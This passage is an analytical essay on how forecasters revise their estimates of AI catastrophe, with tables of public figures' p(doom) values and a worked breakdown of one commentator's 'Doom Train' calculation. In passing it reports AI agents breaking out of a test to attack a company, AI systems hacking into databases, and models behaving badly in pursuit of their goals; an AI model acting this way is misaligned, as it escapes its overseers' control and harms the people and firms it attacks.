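In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that he still didn't know whether his p(doom) was up or down. His reasons had changed, though. He now described the way the technology had turned out as a gift, because it imitated human values and reasoning and wasn't an agent by default, but he was concerned that companies would cut corners to win the race. He didn't mention the improvement in governance that he had praised the year before.

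### Did the stated reason cause the change?

People who become more worried about AI can usually find a respectable reason afterwards. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith describes people who try a new AI model, find it impressive and become much more afraid of AI. This is reasonable if the model is better than they expected, but they should already have accounted for any progress they expected.

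Carlsmith illustrates the mistake with GPT-6, then a model of the distant future. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be frighteningly clever. She guesses that her p(doom) would be 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall p(doom) is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. The model turns out to be as clever as she thought likely, but it scares her so much that she now says 50%. Its abilities explain only the rise from 18% to 20%, though she might attribute the whole increase to them. The other 30 points come from her reaction to seeing it. If she had foreseen that reaction and trusted it, she would have started at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

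He recognised the pattern in himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet some part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the latest. He concludes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be higher than their present one.

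His own p(doom) by 2070 more than doubled soon after he published his 5% estimate, a change that by his rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. In the essay, he attributes the revision to how he expected to feel if he faced a machine that was better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. His old numbers implied only an 8% risk once APS systems were feasible, and he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He says he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify the change, but he thinks he may just have been wrong, in which case it is best to "just say oops".

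In 2022 he had attributed the same revision to greater worry about premises two to five, which run from incentives to disempowerment. Both explanations can be true, since a person who realises that a total is too low has to raise the probability of at least one premise. But together they suggest that he may have changed the total first and the premises afterwards. If so, the fact that he named those premises is weaker evidence that he had learned something new about each of them.

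Estimates can still rise predictably without any mistake. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a boat on a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you so. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. The contributor whose timelines shortened because no slowdown had come reasoned this way. The same reasoning couldn't justify a jump from 8% to 50%, because the missing sign is not evidence of a bigger waterfall.

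Cotra's account also holds up fairly well. She had already given an 80% chance that existing methods would produce transformative AI once developers scaled them up far enough. If scaling was the only route, even becoming certain of this could have raised her probability for 2036 by only a quarter. That probability more than doubled, so most of the change must have come from other factors, as her list implies.

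She also described social pressure in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier judgement look bad, which discouraged her from moving too far. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that hers were too long and very little that they were too short. One reader of her post noticed that people gave quite similar median dates despite offering very different arguments about timelines, which we would expect if some of them chose their dates partly by looking at each other's.

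The contributor who went from 30% to 25% gives the clearest of the nine explanations, because they say what they had expected as well as what happened. GPT-4's abilities mostly matched their expectations, so they kept their timelines, but governments' reaction surprised them, so they changed their estimate of society's response. However, they wrote this after the event and may have misremembered what they had expected.

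A change of feeling isn't necessarily a mistake either. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and compares this to trusting a soldier to know what a casualty means. He makes an exception for known biases. Someone afraid of flying shouldn't raise their estimated chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. He thinks his present self should also take it seriously if he turns out to be less afraid when he meets advanced AI. He also mentions Grace's suggestion that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at a time. If so, a new model might change someone's estimate by reminding them of an argument they had known for years.

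The most reliable way to separate reasons from justifications is to write down the reasons in advance. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, written after its author skimmed Carlsmith's essay, lists predictions for the next year or so and how the author's views should change if those predictions are wrong. The author calls the forecasts speculative and imprecise, but even rough notes make it harder to choose a convenient explanation later.

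Such notes would be especially useful for an event like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which bears on two factors at once. Suppose that at the start of the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance that alignment was hard and, separately, a 50% chance that society's response would be inadequate. If a catastrophe needs both, her p(doom) was 25%. She had also written down how likely she thought two events were:

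| Event during the year | If things are bad | If things are good |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break out of a test and attack a company | 60%, if alignment is hard | 20%, if it is easy |
| People notice and stop such an attack before it does serious harm | 35%, if the response is inadequate | 70%, if it is adequate |

After the attack, her probability that alignment is hard should rise to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Because people noticed and stopped the agents, her probability of an inadequate response should fall to 0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.7) = 33%. Multiplying the two gives 25%, the same as her estimate before the attack.

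## How often did totals change with no factor identified?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people changed their p(doom) without saying which factor had changed. A new count can't answer this for the months around ChatGPT's release, because hardly anyone gave comparable totals before and after it. Of the twelve people in the first table below, two did, and neither visibly changed their estimate. Five people changed their totals between two later dates. One gave no reason, two named a factor, and the other two changes probably depend mostly on how much the person defers to others.

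Public lists, such as the campaign group PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* and Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, don't help much because they don't follow individuals over time. Field surveyed experts to learn why they disagree with each other, not why individual experts change their minds.

### What qualifies, and how to sort it

The main count includes only people who stated one total before 30 November 2022 and another after it. Both totals must have known dates and refer to roughly the same event. Totals recalled years later don't qualify, since someone who says "I used to be at 30%" may remember it wrongly.

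Each change then goes into one of four groups:

- The person gave values for the factors at both dates, so anyone can divide the change among them.
- The person named a factor but gave no numbers for it.
- The person changed their method, their definition of doom or their deference to other people. Someone who starts averaging her own estimate with the superforecasters' will report a new total even if she has learned nothing about AI.
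- The person gave no reason.

When several of these apply, the change goes into the group that accounts for most of it.

### Totals on either side of ChatGPT

The table covers eight prominent people and four writers who have explained their estimates at length.

| Person | Before 30 November 2022 | After | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | More than 10%, by 2070 (May 2022) | More than 10%, within his lifetime (2023) | Roughly; no visible change |
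| Ord | 1 in 10, within 100 years (2020) | No clear rise or fall (February 2024) | Yes; no visible change |
| Kokotajlo | 65%, power-seeking AI by 2070 (2021) | 70%, AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity (June 2024) | No; different events |
| Lifland | About 50%, no deadline (September 2022); 35–40%, by 2070 (October 2022) | 35%, in someone else's list (March 2023) | No; may be an old figure |
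| Hinton | No dated total | More than 50% (2024); 10–20% (quoted in 2026) | No |
| Bengio | No dated total | About 20% (2023) | No |
| Yudkowsky | No dated total | Above 90%, in someone else's list (March 2023) | No |
| Scott Alexander | No dated total | About 33% (March 2023) | No |
| Amodei | No dated total | 10–25% (October 2023); 25% (September 2025) | No |
| Musk | No dated total | Somewhere around 10–25% (by March 2025) | No |
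| Christiano | No dated total | 11% to 46%, depending on the event (2023) | No |
| porby | No dated total | About 30% (2023) | No |

The main count therefore covers only two people, Carlsmith and Ord, and neither reported a change in his total. Their estimates are also too coarse to show some changes. Carlsmith's "more than 10%" would still be true if his estimate had risen from 11% to 40%, and Ord rounds to the nearest factor of ten. Carlsmith's well-documented revision from 5% doesn't count because he had made it by May 2022.

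Kokotajlo's two estimates come closest to counting as a change. His 65% covered only Carlsmith's premises. The 70% that The New York Times reported after he left OpenAI covers any way in which advanced AI might destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and this broader scope could explain the extra five points. If we counted the difference as a change anyway, it would be the only one, so the share of changes with no identified factor would be one out of one, which is too few cases to support a percentage.

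Most of the prominent people don't qualify because they weren't giving numbers before ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio, for example, began to warn about AI in 2023, according to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers have a total from 2021 or 2022 but no later one to compare it with. The superforecasters' median total rose between 2022 and 2023, but the group's membership also changed.

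Readers could mistake two of the figures in Lifland's row for a fall of 15 points across the release of ChatGPT. He gave about 50%, with no deadline, in September 2022, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed him at 35% the following March. A few weeks before the release, though, Lifland had also given 35–40% for the risk by 2070, and Alexander may have been repeating that estimate.

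Even the direction of a change can be hard to establish. Two forum commenters tried to work out how the estimate of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, had changed since a lecture in which he put the risk of doom below 50%. One inferred from an interview that he now thought the risk was lower because people had begun to pay attention. The other had heard him say in a different interview that it had gone up, at least if dangers other than AI are included.

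Some people also expect their own estimates to change. When Alexander gave his 33%, he wrote that he goes "back and forth more than I can really justify". Christiano had said much the same about his estimates, and his latest public statement gives no number. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Because this prediction is conditional, it can't be compared directly with his 46%.

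### Changes between two later dates

Five people have two different totals that both seem to date from after ChatGPT's release, though two of them recalled the earlier figure rather than stating it at the time. One pair comes from the contributor to *How did you update on AI Safety in 2023?* who credited governments' reaction to GPT-4. Another is in the 2025 forum post *My AI Vibes are Shifting*. Hinton's higher figure is in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* and his lower one is in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Liam Robins gives by far the most detail, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026).

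| Person | Earlier total | Later total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor joining the UK's AI Safety Institute | About 30% (before GPT-4) | About 25% (end of 2023) | Factor named, no numbers |
| Writer of the "vibes" post | 5% (about two years earlier) | About 1% (2025) | Factors named, no numbers |
| Hinton | More than 50% (2024) | 10–20% (quoted in 2026) | Probably definition or deference |
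| Robins | 3.38% (June 2025) | 17.42% (August 2026) | Mostly method and deference |
| Amodei | 10–25% (October 2023) | 25% (September 2025) | No reason given |

In this sorting, one of the five changes has no identified factor, but the two uncertain rows could easily alter that count. Amodei's 25% is at the top of his earlier range, so he may not have changed his mind. If he is excluded, all four remaining changes have an identified factor.

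Hinton may not have changed his mind either. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the "more than 50 percent" as his personal estimate, so the lower range may allow for colleagues who are less worried. PauseAI's entry for him concerns extinction within 30 years if AI goes unregulated, which is narrower than an existential threat in general. If neither explanation is right, the fall in his estimate is also unexplained, and the count becomes two out of five. Hinton might accept that, since he told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling."

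The result also depends on who asked the question. The 2023 forum thread invited people to explain how they had updated, so its contributors named factors. An interviewer who asks a chief executive for his p(doom) usually gets a number and doesn't ask for the reasons behind it. Amodei may have had detailed reasons in 2025 that nobody asked him for. People who talk about p(doom) in public are also much more likely to appear here than the thousands of researchers who have changed their minds quietly or never settled on a number. The one-in-five figure therefore describes only these five people and shouldn't be read as a rate for the field.

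*How did LW update p(doom) after LLMs blew up?*, an April 2023 thread on the forum LessWrong (LW), gives a little more evidence from closer to the event. Only three of the people who replied clearly say that their p(doom) had changed, and none gives figures. The first had become more worried because large language models (LLMs) seemed to show that intelligence doesn't bring morality with it, and because powerful models would be cheap and widely available. Another had become less worried, despite shorter timelines, because machines might now learn what people mean by "good" before they were capable of serious deception. The third identified no factor, saying only that an already high estimate had "increased modestly but not fundamentally after recent advances".

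Other replies discussed only timelines. One commenter had expected the dangerous period around 2045 and now gave significant probability to the current decade, but didn't say how this affected their total. The person who started the thread complained that many people had raised their p(doom) because of shorter timelines without asking whether language models were safer than the AI they used to imagine. Someone later warned against raising an estimate every time other people seem irrational about AI, since this can mean counting one argument several times.

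### The Doom Train

Robins is the only one of the five who published values for his factors at both dates, and his case is useful because he shows nearly all his working. He is a commentator rather than an AI researcher, and was studying mathematics at George Washington University when he first did the calculation.

Robins used the "Doom Train", a list by Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Each of its eleven "stops" is a claim that would give someone a reason not to expect doom. Robins merged two stops into a claim about whether people could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it. He gave no probability for the last stop, which is the claim that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

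| Claim | June 2025 | August 2026 | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 5% | Timelines |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | Timelines |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | None |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% | Alignment difficulty |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% | Alignment difficulty |
| People can align superintelligence | 20% | 20% | Alignment difficulty |
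| People will stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | Response |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | None |
| If superintelligence is aligned, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | Partly response |

Robins set out his calculation as a flowchart, and the following steps reproduce his 2026 result. His estimates give a 93.1% chance that AGI arrives, far surpasses humans and can threaten them physically. Multiplying by the chances that it isn't moral, that it tries to take over and that nobody aligns it leaves 47.5%. People fail to stop it in 70% of those cases, and it spares them in 1% of the cases where they fail, which leaves 32.9%.

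The other 9.3 percentage points come from futures in which the AI is moral, unambitious or successfully aligned. The calculation still gives these futures a 20% chance of a bad ending, and counts all of that 20% as doom. This is questionable, because in 2025 Robins had defined the good ending as a utopian future, and a future can fall short of utopia without being doom.

The total, which he calls his inside view, is 42.2%, up from 37.5% in June 2025. Three changes produced this rise. If we average over the orders in which he could have made them, shorter timelines added 4.4 points, his doubts about intelligence and goodness added 4.3, and his greater confidence in society's response subtracted 4.1.

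Robins gives reasons for each of these. For the first, he cites a year of rapid progress in AI agents, and for the third, a series of frightening but limited accidents that made companies and officials pay attention. His explanation for the second is weaker. He mentions AI systems that did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into databases, but calls this evidence fairly weak and says his views on moral philosophy had also shifted. A year earlier, he had told Shapira that someone could plausibly argue him down to 15% on this claim.

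Shapira doesn't think the stops are independent enough to multiply their probabilities rigorously. He gave his p(doom) as 50% in 2025 and again in 2026, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*. His total didn't change over the year in which Robins's inside view moved by five points, though he sees little value in arguing over the difference between 20% and 60%.

### Why 3% became 17%

The inside view was never the number in Robins's titles. It first passed through a discount for other people's opinions, which he changed twice.

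| Date | Inside view | Share he kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 30.63% | 9% | 2.76% |
| 23 June 2025 | 37.54% | 9% | 3.38% |
| Soon afterwards, on the podcast | About 38% | 22% | About 8% |
| August 2026 | 42.22% | 41% | 17.42% |

The first version of Robins (2025) was titled *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, and one forum still has it under that title. Robins multiplied his inside-view estimate by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem to be worried either. Together, these adjustments reduced the estimate to 9% of its original value.

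Eleven days later, he updated the post. After Anthropic published research in which AI models behaved badly in pursuit of their goals, he cut his probability that AGI would be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That lowered his probability that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25% and raised the total to 3.38%. On its own, this small revision would belong in the first group, since we can trace all of it to alignment difficulty.

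Robins next revised his estimate while discussing it with Shapira in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, for reasons unrelated to the eleven claims. He softened the three multipliers to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his total rose from about 3% to about 8%. Hearing Shapira read out endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by former US security officials helped persuade him. A few minutes later he said his gut feeling was about 5%.

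In 2026 he dropped the discounts for history and for insiders altogether. For the superforecasters, he replaced the multiplier with a weighted average. It gives 60% of the weight to their unconfirmed 2026 median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050, and 40% to his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

To see how much of the rise came from his views about AI, we can apply each year's discount to each year's inside view.

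| | 2025 discount | 2026 discount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 inside view (37.54%) | 3.38% | 15.54% |
| 2026 inside view (42.22%) | 3.80% | 17.42% |

Robins's total rose by 14 percentage points. The inside view contributes 0.4 points, or 3% of the increase, if he updates it first, and 1.9 points, or 13%, if he updates it last. The average of the two shares is 8%, and the new discount accounts for the rest. Robins also says that most of the increase came from changing his model. If we start from the total of 8% he reached on the podcast, which the 2026 post doesn't mention, the inside view's share is between 12% and 21%.

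On a logarithmic scale, 44% of the change comes from trusting the superforecasters less, 31% from dropping the discount for insiders, 18% from dropping the discount for history, and 7% from the inside view.

Some of the change in the discount reflects events. Robins points to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow the pace of progress. Insiders no longer seemed calm, which removed a reason for thinking his inside view too high and so pushed his total up. But the alarm also lowered the inside view itself, because worried companies and governments are more likely to stop a dangerous AI.

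Other reasons for the change were available from the start. Within a day of the first post, a reader who worked in government told him that he greatly overestimated what senior officials knew and should ignore them entirely. Another reader pointed out that the superforecasters he relied on came from a study that had deliberately recruited sceptics. The 2025 post mentions the main objection to its discount for history, which is that people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived.

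The old method also had a mathematical flaw. Robins called his three multipliers Bayes factors, which should multiply odds, but he multiplied the probability. Applied to the odds, they would have turned 37.54% into 5.1% instead of 3.38%. One reader noticed that his total could never have exceeded 9%, even starting from 100%. The reader also suspected that Robins might have chosen different multipliers if his calculation had given a different result.

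Robins denied on the podcast that he had picked the multipliers to bring the number down, and said that his intuition of about 3% came from the same considerations. But he had expected a result between 1% and 5% before he began, and in 2026 he recalled discounting the inside view because it "seemed far too high". Both accounts could be true, so it is hard to tell whether he derived the total from the multipliers or chose them to fit a total he already expected.

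His new weight is no better supported, and he calls it largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% instead of 60% would have made his total 9.1%. The superforecasters' exact figure matters much less, since raising it from 0.88% to 5% would have given him only 19.9%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same weight and beliefs about AI, would have given him 4.9%.
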